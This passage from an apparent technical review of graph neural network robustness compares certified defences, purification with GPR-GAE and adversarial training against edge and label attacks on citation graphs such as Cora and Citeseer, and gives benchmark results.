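GPromptShield offers two remedies. MD-PT gives special prompts to nodes that look vulnerable because they have few links, differ from their neighbours or have a link that a detector like GOOD-AT's flags as false. IA-PT trains a small network on the features alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels when learning the prompts.

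Song and colleagues test GPromptShield under what they call "adaptive attacks", but these are transfer attacks, originally designed to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. They come from a collection published by Mujkanovic and colleagues, which Song and colleagues say contains about 2,700 graphs. The attacker could not optimise through any part of GPromptShield.

Even so, MD-PT's accuracy on Cora-ML, with ten labels per class and a model pretrained with GraphMAE, fell from 78.3% on the clean graph to 44–48% on the four kinds of attacked graph. On the graphs made to attack SVD-GCN, it reached 44.2%, while GPF-plus, an existing prompt method with no defence, reached 54.0%. IA-PT was less accurate than MD-PT on the clean graph, at 72.4%, but much more accurate on the attacked graphs, at 66–68%.

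IA-PT's advantage is plausible because changing edges cannot affect labels that come from the features alone. But the frozen GNN still combines neighbours when it predicts, so an attacker could search for edges that mislead it with the learned prompts in place. Against MD-PT, an attacker could also try adding links between similar, well-connected nodes, which its degree and similarity rules would not single out.

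## Can a defence be proved to withstand every attack within a budget?

Even a strong adaptive attack may miss harmful changes, so only a certificate can prove that a prediction withstands every attack within a budget. A certified prediction may still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and covered by a certificate. A node without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof may be too weak to cover it.

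### Voting over noisy copies

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, introduced a certificate that works for any GNN because it uses only the model's outputs. The method, sparse randomised smoothing, has four steps:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each edge with probability $p_-$ and linking each unlinked pair with probability $p_+$.
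2. Classify the target node on this copy with an ordinary GNN.
3. Repeat this for many copies and predict the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate how low that class's share of the votes could fall if an attacker changed a given number of edges. If it must stay above half, the prediction has a certificate.

This works because the random noise often makes the attacker's changes to the original graph or undoes them in the attacked one, so the two graphs produce many of the same copies.

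Earlier methods flipped edges and non-edges with the same probability, which adds too many random edges to a sparse graph. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that on Cora-ML, a flip probability of 1% gives each node about 28 random edges, while the average node has about six genuine ones. With separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges, the defender can delete many and add few.

### From a vote share to a guarantee

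The calculation is simplest when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose $p_- = 0.6$ and the correct class gets 98% of the votes on the original graph. An attacker then deletes $r$ edges. The noise has deleted those same edges in a fraction $0.6^r$ of the original graph's copies, and these copies are distributed exactly like copies of the attacked graph. At worst, all the wrong votes came from these copies. The wrong share on the attacked graph is therefore at most $0.02/0.6^r$, which is 43% for six deletions and 71% for seven, so the certificate covers up to six deletions.

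Added edges are harder to cover. If the attacker adds $r$ edges, the noise deletes all of them in a fraction $0.6^r$ of the copies. Every other copy contains at least one added edge, which no copy of the original graph can contain, so the original votes give no information about how those copies will be classified. The correct class is therefore guaranteed only $0.98 \times 0.6^r$ of the votes. That is 59% for one added edge and 35% for two, so the certificate covers only one. Covering more additions requires noise that also adds edges.

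With both kinds of noise, the method groups the copies by how many of the attacker's changed pairs the noise has flipped. If $r_q$ and $\tilde r_q$ are the probabilities that a copy of the original and of the attacked graph falls into group $q$, and $p$ is the original vote share, the lowest possible share after the attack is

$$\min_{h}\sum_q h_q\,\tilde r_q \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_q h_q\, r_q = p, \quad 0 \le h_q \le 1.$$

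Here $h_q$ is the fraction of group $q$ that votes for the class. Assigning the votes first to the groups most typical of the original graph compared with the attacked one gives the minimum. For $r$ changes there are only $r+1$ groups, however large the graph is.

The table shows the vote share a class needs on the original graph to keep its majority, calculated with this formula for $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$.

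| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All added (%) | 82.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| All deleted (%) | 69.7 | 81.6 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 95.9 |

The defender can only estimate the true vote share from a sample, so the method uses a lower confidence limit. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the limit at 95% confidence is about 99.997%. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability. It also applies only to the majority vote, not to the GNN that casts the votes.

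Deletion certificates can also help against added edges. If an attacker has added edges, the clean graph is the received graph minus those edges, so a certificate against deletions proves that the prediction would have been the same on the clean graph. An attacker can't forge such a certificate, but can add enough edges to make it unobtainable.

### Certified accuracy on Citeseer

Gosch and colleagues used this method, with the same two probabilities and 100,000 samples, to compare their adversarially trained models with other GNNs on new nodes. The table shows some of their Citeseer results. The last three columns are for the majority vote.

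| Accuracy (%) | Without noise | Vote, no changes | Certified, 3 added | Certified, 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 71.8 | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 73.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 72.6 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

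The GCN loses almost half its accuracy even without an attack. In a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes, this noise adds about 21 random links to each node and leaves an average of 1.4 genuine ones. A model can hardly do well on such copies unless it mostly ignores the links.

A network that uses only node features gives the same answer on every copy of the graph, so it is trivially certified against any number of edge changes. In Jin and colleagues' tests of ProGNN, such a network reached 63.8% on Citeseer. The data splits differ, but Soft-Median-GDC's 62.0% is no better, and the adversarially trained GPRGNN's 69.1% is only about five points higher. Self-training could explain much of this difference. The GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD relied least on the links and lost only half a point between no changes and three added edges. The 69.1% is a real guarantee, but it is weak evidence that the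 model can use the graph while resisting attacks.

### Training on the certificate itself

A defender can train the model to raise the guaranteed result instead of training it on attacked graphs. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* does this for GCNs, but only for changes to node features.

Suppose a node's correct class leads its closest rival by a score of 1.2, and an attacker may change two words. In a model without nonlinear steps, the two most influential words might lower the lead by 0.5 and 0.4. The worst case is then a lead of 0.3, which is still positive, so the node has a certificate. In a real GCN, the nonlinear steps make the exact worst case hard to find. The method therefore solves an easier problem that allows everything the network could compute and some things it couldn't. The resulting lead, $\underline m_i(\theta)$, can only be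 too low, so a positive value is still a valid proof. Training then minimises a penalty such as

$$\max\big(0,\; M - \underline m_i(\theta)\big),$$

where $M$ is the lead the defender wants to guarantee. With $M = 1$, the node above has a penalty of 0.7, and training can reduce it by making the two words less influential.

Only a few nodes had certificates after ordinary training, and many were provably vulnerable even at small budgets. Training on the certificate made the models up to four times as robust. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) also offers a certificate that can guide training. This certificate uses abstract interpretation, which tracks the range of values each layer could produce.

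Edge changes are harder to analyse this way because they alter how the network combines nodes. Bojchevski and colleagues note that the direct certificates for edge changes available in 2020 covered few architectures and gave weaker guarantees when the budget was only global. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) certifies a trained GNN directly, without voting. The defender specifies which edges an attacker could change and how many, and the method tests whether any permitted combination of changes would alter the prediction.

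### When the attacker changes the training data

These certificates assume a trained model with fixed parameters. Under poisoning, a proof has to cover the training as well.

One approach assumes that the network is extremely wide, so that its training follows a known formula, the neural tangent kernel, which gives the final predictions directly from the training data. This turns the two-level poisoning problem into an ordinary optimisation problem. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses this approach to certify against poisoned node features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extends it to false training labels by giving each label a yes-or-no variable in a mixed-integer linear program. The result is exact for sufficiently wide networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against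 Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this method can handle only 100 to 200 training labels, and presents another that needs no assumption about width and also covers poisoned edges.

Their method splits the edges into $k$ groups, trains a separate GNN on each group and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each edge to a group using only the features of its two endpoints. Adding or deleting an edge therefore affects one group and changes at most one vote. If 500 of 800 GNNs vote for a class and 179 for the runner-up, 160 edge changes can't overturn the result, because each change reduces the lead by at most two. This guarantee has no sampling error, but it assumes the attacker can't change the features.

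Splitting a sparse graph leaves few edges in each group. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, which comes to about ten edges per group with 800 groups. Without added edges, the vote became less accurate than a features-only network at about 30 groups. Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore add artificial edges within each group. A first GNN predicts the classes, the method links nodes that this GNN confidently assigns to the same class, and a second GNN trains on the enlarged graph. This depends on homophily. In their tests on artificial graphs, the certificates became useful when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

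They consider a certificate against edge changes useful only while its certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of a network that uses only node features. This standard is hard to meet on small citation graphs. With 30% of nodes labelled, the features-only network had 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML, compared with 78.8% for a GCN trained on the whole graph. On Citeseer it was more accurate than the GCN (70.4% against 67.5%). The certified accuracy of PGNNCert, an earlier certificate that also splits the graph, stayed below the features-only network's accuracy on every graph in their comparison.

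The edge certificates scaled to PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, but adding artificial edges required too much computation on the arXiv graph. Certificates against false labels scaled to arXiv because their method splits the labels and leaves the graph whole. It is unclear how much more robust the voting models are than the proofs guarantee. A Meta-PGD attack transferred from a GCN hardly affected them, but nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack for this kind of defence.

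### Certifying a preprocessing defence

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, so a defender can treat a filter and the GNN that follows it as one model. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, used smoothing to certify Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN. They added up the certified accuracy for one change, two changes and so on. A total of 0.21, for example, could mean that 21% of nodes are certified against one change and none against two.

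| Total certified accuracy | Cora-ML, added | Cora-ML, deleted | Citeseer, added | Citeseer, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 4.42 | 0.11 | 3.88 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.01 | 4.39 | 0.04 | 3.96 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.08 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

Both defences did worse than the undefended GCN against added edges. In the same set-up, Geisler and colleagues later obtained 0.66 on Cora-ML and 0.57 on Citeseer with Soft-Median-GDC. Jaccard-GCN's result is surprising, since a similarity filter should remove many of the random edges. This may be because the filter cleaned only the training graph and not the noisy copies.

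*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repairs every noisy copy before the GNN classifies it. The certificate remains valid because the repair step is part of the classifier. One version uses Jaccard similarity to delete unlikely edges and add likely ones, and another learns its similarity measure. Both set their thresholds according to the amount of noise. The method can also discard votes in which the GNN had low confidence, and Lai and colleagues prove that an adapted certificate still holds.

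On Citeseer, with noise strong enough to certify against 20 added edges, the ordinary smoothed GCN had 14.7% accuracy. The learned repair raised this to 70.9%, and with the confidence filter, certified accuracy reached 72.6%. The gain is large partly because the ordinary model did worse than random guessing among six classes. The guarantee covers any 20 added edges, including links to papers with similar words. Since the average node has fewer than four genuine links, a model that passes this test can't be relying much on the links it receives.

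Computation is a bigger obstacle for other preprocessing defences. Lai and colleagues calculate the similarity of every pair of nodes once and reuse it for all the copies. SVD-GCN would need a new decomposition for each copy. If each decomposition took one second, 100,000 copies would take more than a day. ProGNN would have to learn a new graph and classifier for each copy.

Repairing the graph once and adding the noise afterwards would take much less computation, but the certificate would cover changes to the repaired graph, while the attacker changes the original. For the Jaccard rule this makes no difference as long as the features are clean, because the rule tests each edge separately. Changing three edges in the original therefore changes at most three in the repaired graph. With SVD-GCN, a single false edge alters weights throughout the graph. GOOD-AT's detectors use GCN outputs that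 depend on neighbouring edges, so one added edge can change how they classify several others. For these two defences, a certificate for the repaired graph gives no direct guarantee for the original.

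## When is preprocessing the better choice, and when adversarial training?

Most tests compare graph repair methods with each other or adversarially trained models with each other. Lee and Park compare the two approaches directly, on new nodes and under attacks with full access to each defended model. They argue that a separate purifier should handle false edges, so that one classifier does not have to learn both to use the graph and to resist false edges. Their experiments are stronger evidence for the purifier than their theory is.

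### Does adversarial training have to cost accuracy?

An edge change can affect only the nodes within its reach, which is two steps in a two-layer GCN. Lee and Park use this to split the loss of adversarial training into two parts. For an attacked graph $A'$, let $U$ be the nodes that the changes do not reach, $T$ the nodes that they do reach, and $\lambda$ the share of all nodes that belong to $U$. Then

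$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{v \in U}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(A,X)_v, y_v\big) + (1-\lambda)\cdot \max_{A'}\, \operatorname*{mean}_{v \in T}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_v, y_v\big).$$

The first part of the loss is called the accuracy term, because it is the ordinary loss on the clean graph, and the second is called the robustness term. If an attack reaches four of ten nodes, and the mean loss is 0.9 on those four and 0.2 on the other six, the total is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48.

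The proof sorts the nodes into two groups and adds up the loss of each, but it does not show that lowering one term raises the other. Under the formula, different parameters could reduce the two losses to 0.1 and 0.7. The groups also depend on which edges the attacker changes, so $\lambda$ is not a fixed weight that the defender sets.

For some models, almost all the weight falls on the robustness term and very little on the accuracy term. GPRGNN, for example, combines information from up to ten steps away, and when hundreds of edges are changed in a graph the size of Cora, nearly every node is within ten steps of a changed edge. Even so, GPRGNN had 79.5% accuracy on the clean graph after adversarial training in Lee and Park's own tests.

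Their informal argument is stronger. If the attacks used in training have a large budget, the original labels of the attacked nodes may no longer fit the changed data. The model learns little from such examples, so defenders keep the budget low, which leaves the model exposed to larger attacks. This agrees with the theorem of Gosch, Sturm and colleagues that robustness does not reduce accuracy when it is required only against changes that preserve a node's most likely class. But if so, the conflict comes from the choice of training attacks, and limiting the changes around each node could reduce it without a purifier.

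The measurements do not settle whether robustness and accuracy trade off either. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the more accurate models on Cora-ML also had a higher RAUC, their summary of robustness over many attack budgets. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because RAUC is the area under a curve that starts at the clean accuracy. A model that is three points better at every budget gets a larger area even though attacks lower its accuracy by just as much. They had also tuned each defence to be more robust at constant clean accuracy, which would hide a trade-off within that defence. None of their seven defences used adversarial training.

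In Gosch and colleagues' tests on Citeseer, GPRGNN was half a point less accurate on the clean graph with adversarial training than without it. The adversarially trained GPRGNN was still 1.7 points more accurate than an ordinary GCN, but this advantage came from the architecture, since an ordinary GPRGNN was 2.2 points more accurate than the GCN. Clean accuracy rose with adversarial training for ChebNetII, from 73.1% to 75.7%, and for GAT, from 68.4% to 72.8%. Self-training probably explains part of these gains. In Lee and Park's tests on Cora, self-training alone raised GAT's clean accuracy from 76.4% to 79.4%, and adversarial training with LR-BCD brought it to 80.7%.

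However, adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by 2.2 points on Squirrel, and Xu and colleagues also measured losses with large training budgets. With a moderate budget, adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by at most a point or two on citation graphs, and sometimes not at all. The loss can be larger on heterophilic graphs or with a rigid model.

### Learning to repair random damage

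Lee and Park's purifier, GPR-GAE, is a graph auto-encoder, a network that turns each node into a list of numbers and reconstructs the edges from these lists. It learns from a clean graph without class labels or attacks. Each training round has four steps:

1. Add random edges, one and a half times as many as the graph contains.
2. Delete a random 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the added ones.
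3. Give every remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.
4. Score all the genuine and added edges, and adjust the network so that genuine ones score close to 1 and added ones close to 0.

From a graph with 1,000 edges, this produces a damaged one with 800 genuine edges and 1,200 false ones. That is far more damage than most attacks do, and Lee and Park chose it to cover a wide range of possible changes. The random weights matter because the purifier later works on graphs it has already partly repaired, whose edges have fractional weights.

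The scores depend on how the network represents the nodes. An ordinary GCN is a poor choice because a false edge makes its two endpoints look more alike, which makes the edge harder to detect. In the toy model that averages scores, a +1 node with three +1 neighbours has a mean of 1, and a −1 node with three −1 neighbours has a mean of −1. A false link between them changes these means to 0.6 and −0.6.

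GPR-GAE avoids this by describing each node with eight filters instead of one. Filter $k$ computes

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\,\hat A^m X W, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7,$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, here without self-links. This is the same kind of sum that GPRGNN uses, but each filter has its own reach and its own learned coefficients. Filter 0 contains only the node's own features, which no edge change can alter. A filter with coefficients 1 and −1 subtracts the neighbours' mean from the node's own score. In the toy example this difference is 0 before the attack and 0.5 after it, a sign that something is wrong around the node. The purifier joins the eight results into one long list per node, and a small network scores each edge from the lists of its two endpoints.

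At test time, the purifier repairs the graph over several steps:

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\big(\hat S^{(t)} - A^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $\hat S^{(t)}$ holds the purifier's scores for the edges of the current graph, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move towards them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an edge of weight 1 and score 0.2 drops to 0.6. The lower weight reduces the edge's influence on its endpoints, so the next round of scores can be more accurate. The repair stops when the graph changes by less than 0.1%, or after five steps. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 1, so each step replaced the old weights with the new scores. The classifier receives the final weights without rounding.

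Lee and Park tested simpler versions on Citeseer. A version that replaced the filters with a GCN did badly, especially under attack. Another, which scored the edges once and then kept or deleted each one, was more accurate than the full method on the clean graph but lost much more accuracy under a large transfer attack. So the purifier still has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even though it is separate from the classifier.

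### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lee and Park prove that repeated repair converges, assuming that the purifier $f$ brings any two graphs near the clean one closer together, so that $\|f(G_1) - f(G_2)\| \le L\,\|G_1 - G_2\|$ with $L < 1$. Each repair step then shrinks the distance between two such graphs to at most $1 - \alpha(1-L)$ times its previous value. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that the process converges to a single graph $G^*$, which a further step would leave unchanged.

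The theorem does not guarantee that $G^*$ is the clean graph. A purifier that deletes every edge meets the assumption with $L = 0$ and converges in one step to a graph with no edges. The assumption is also stricter than a defender would want. If the purifier left unchanged both a clean graph and the same graph with one more genuine citation, the distance between them would stay the same, so $L$ could not be below 1.

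To check the assumption, Lee and Park added random edges to each test graph to make 100 pairs of damaged graphs, then measured the distance within each pair before and after one repair step. The largest ratio of the distance after to the distance before was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the graph. But $L$ must bound this ratio for every possible pair, so 100 random pairs can only show that $L$ is at least this large. The pairs also differed only in random edges, which a good purifier scores low anyway. Pairs that differ in a genuine edge, or in one chosen by an attacker, would be a harder test.

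### Results under attacks that know the purifier

Every step of GPR-GAE has a gradient, so an attacker can run PR-BCD or LR-BCD against the purifier and classifier together. Lee and Park ran these attacks in the inductive set-up of Gosch and colleagues, with budgets of 10%, 25% and 50% of the test nodes' edges. The adversarially trained models in the table were trained on PR-BCD attacks with a 20% budget and also used self-training, while the classifiers behind the purifier used neither adversarial training nor self-training.

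| Accuracy on Cora (%) | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 64.2 | 60.1 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 51.7 | 34.6 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 61.3 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 55.6 | 49.4 | 33.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
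| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 64.2 |

The purifier did better under every attack in the table, but on the clean graph the adversarially trained GCN was slightly more accurate than the GCN with GPR-GAE. The 50% results are a little unfair to adversarial training, which used a 20% budget, but at 10% the purifier still led by nine points under PR-BCD. Lee and Park's adversarially trained GPRGNN was also weaker than the original. Gosch and colleagues reported 70.0% on Cora after training and testing with LR-BCD at 25%, while Lee and Park's rerun of that combination got 64.8%. The splits and attack settings differ, but the purifier's 76.4% is well above both figures.

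The purifier was ahead on Citeseer, Cora-ML, PubMed and the heterophilic graph Chameleon, though Lee and Park show these results only as charts. They tuned the attack to each kind of defence more carefully than most designers do, trying eight losses and three block sizes. The plain margin loss worked best against the purifier, and the tanh margin loss worked best against the other models.

A stronger attack may still well lower these numbers. Athalye and colleagues found that image defences can spoil gradients by repeating a computation, and GPR-GAE repeats its repair up to five times. If each step shrinks differences to 40% of their size, roughly the value measured on Cora, five steps shrink the gradient to about 1%. This is only a warning sign, because an attack may still find the right edges from the gradients' relative sizes. A brute-force search or the evolutionary attack EvA would avoid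 the problem because neither uses gradients, but Lee and Park tried neither.

They also could not run an adaptive attack on the arXiv graph, because the attack has to keep the purifier's numbers for every candidate edge in memory at once. They remark that this "could be seen as an advantage". It does make an attack harder, but an attacker searching without gradients could process the edges in batches, as the defender does. Under a transfer attack with a 25% budget, the purifier raised a GCN's accuracy on arXiv from 43.1% to 49.2%. It lowered clean accuracy from 70.8% to 69.1%, a larger drop than the one point GPRGNN lost with adversarial training on the same graph.

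The evidence from certificates favours adversarial training for now. Gosch and colleagues certified 69.1% accuracy on Citeseer for their GPRGNN against three added edges, though the certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies of the graph. Lee and Park report no certificates. A defender could apply the same voting method to the purifier and classifier together, but would have to repair each of the 100,000 noisy copies.

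### When the training graph may already be poisoned

Mujkanovic and colleagues warned that adversarial training on a poisoned graph could reinforce the attack, but they did not test this. The warning is most convincing when the defender uses pseudo-labels. Suppose false links have led the first model to assign an unlabelled paper to the wrong topic. The second model then learns to predict that wrong topic however the nearby edges change, even if the change removes the false links. If the label is correct, adversarial training could instead counteract the attack, because the clean graph may lie within the training budget of the poisoned one, and the model would then also be trained to give the right answer on the clean graph. Poisoning should therefore do less harm to adversarial training on a graph where most nodes have reliable labels.

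A learned purifier can have the same weakness. GPR-GAE treats every edge in its training graph as genuine, so on a poisoned graph it would learn to give the attacker's edges high scores. If the attack had added 5% more edges, about one in 21 of the edges treated as genuine would be the attacker's. That might be too few to matter, but Lee and Park tested only evasion. GOOD-AT also needs a clean graph.

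Other preprocessing methods can start from the poisoned graph. The Jaccard and SVD filters and ProGNN all do, and *FocusedCleaner* (2022) was designed specifically to clean poisoned graphs before training. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Feng et al., 2025) deals with the lack of clean examples in two stages. An anomaly detector first removes many suspicious edges. The method then learns from the resulting rough graph, and uses a measure of how polluted a graph still is to decide how far to trust each further repair. ProGAP, from *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, uses a detector already trained on a different graph, so only that graph has to be clean.

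Preprocessing is therefore the natural choice for a graph of doubtful origin, but it is not safe. Adaptive poisoning attacks removed most of the benefit of the fixed rules and ProGNN, and the newer methods have not been tested as thoroughly. A defender who has a copy of the graph from before any likely attack is in a better position. They could use that copy to train GPR-GAE or for adversarial training, and would then have to defend against evasion rather than poisoning.

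### Other practical differences

The last column of the table shows which of these points Lee and Park tested for both kinds of defence.

| | Preprocessing | Adversarial training | Compared by Lee and Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nodes, clean training graph | Higher accuracy under attack, with GPR-GAE | Lower, but with some certificates | Yes, on five graphs |
| Poisoned training graph | Possible with some methods | Needs a trusted graph | No |
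| Computing cost | Repair after every change to the graph | Many attacks during training, nothing extra later | No timings |
| Existing classifier | Can stay as it is | Needs retraining | Purifier only, with four GNNs |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Depends on how unusual the false edges look | Depends on the training attack | Only PR-BCD and LR-BCD |
| Heterophilic graph | Similarity filters unsuitable, GPR-GAE promising | Helps flexible models | One small graph |
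| Changed features | Edge repair leaves them in place | Possible if training includes them | No |

**Computation.** Adversarial training with 20 attack steps per round needs roughly twenty times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, but the finished model runs as fast as any other GNN. The preprocessing method GPR-GAE trains without attacks, and on the arXiv graph it used only 1% of the edges in each training round, which let it fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of edges, and the defender has to run it again whenever the graph changes. For a social network that gains links every second, these repeated repairs could take more computation than the defender saved by avoiding adversarial training. Adversarial training would suit such a network better if the classifier can stay in use for a long time.

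A bank that has bought a fraud classifier, or spent months validating one, may not be able to retrain it. That rules out adversarial training, but the bank can still use a purifier. Lee and Park tested the purifier GPR-GAE with GCN, GAT, GPRGNN and APPNP, and accuracy under attack mostly followed the classifier's clean accuracy rather than its architecture. With adversarial training, the architecture matters a great deal. To work with GPR-GAE, the classifier must accept fractional edge weights, and not every existing system does.

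**Unfamiliar attacks.** GPR-GAE was trained only on random edges, yet it did better against PR-BCD than models trained on PR-BCD itself. This is good evidence that training on random damage can prepare a purifier for that attack. Adversarial training works somewhat better against the attack used in training, although the difference on Citeseer was small. Under PR-BCD at 25%, GPRGNN reached 64.3% after training on PR-BCD and 60.9% after training on LR-BCD. Both attacks use gradients, so neither study shows how well its defence would work against an attack that searches very differently.

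**Heterophilic graphs.** Unlike the similarity filters, GPR-GAE has no rule against links between dissimilar nodes. Its filters learned a mixture of positive and negative coefficients on both Cora and Chameleon, where only 23% of links join nodes of the same class, though Chameleon has only 890 nodes. Gosch and colleagues tested adversarial training on an artificial heterophilic graph, where it raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 59.6% to 67.0% under LR-BCD at 25% and lowered its clean accuracy from 86.5% to 85.5%. Because the two approaches were tested on different graphs, these results don't show which works better.

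**Changed features.** Ma and colleagues explain that researchers have concentrated on edges partly because earlier work found edge changes more harmful, so few defences have been tested against feature attacks. Of the seven defences Mujkanovic and colleagues studied, only SVD-GCN also processes the features, and in preliminary tests it was hardly more robust to feature changes than a GCN, even without an adaptive attack. GPR-GAE could be worse than no defence against feature changes, because it uses the features to assess the edges. Adversarial training is easier to extend, since the training attack can also change features.

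*TrustGLM* (2025) tested this kind of extension on language models that take a graph as part of their input. Training on varied data made one of them, GraphPrompter, more robust to altered text but did not restore its original accuracy. The paper also used adversarial training on the numbers passed into the models to defend against edge attacks, and the benefit depended on the model and dataset. *TrustGLM* concludes that no single defence was enough against changes to text, edges and prompts.

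### Using both

The two defences act at different points, so a defender could use them together. Lee and Park did not test GPR-GAE with an adversarially trained classifier, but they did test it with a self-trained GCN. This helped under LR-BCD at 25% (from 74.1% to 76.6%) but not under PR-BCD (from 69.7% to 69.0%).

Putting the purifier in front of a GPRGNN that has already had adversarial training would be the easiest combination, but that classifier has learned to rely less on links because many of its training links were false. If the purifier removes most of the false ones, the classifier underuses good evidence for little benefit. It would make more sense to train the purifier first and keep it fixed. In each round, the defender would attack the whole system, repair the attacked graph and train the classifier on the result, so that it learns to cope with the false edges that the purifier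 misses. This would be slow, because a single round with 20 attack steps and up to five repair steps in each could need 100 passes through the purifier. The memory problem that prevented adaptive attacks on arXiv would also return in training.

A defender with a poisoned graph could clean it first and then use adversarial training. The classifier would then learn to resist changes to a graph that still contains any false edges the cleaning missed.
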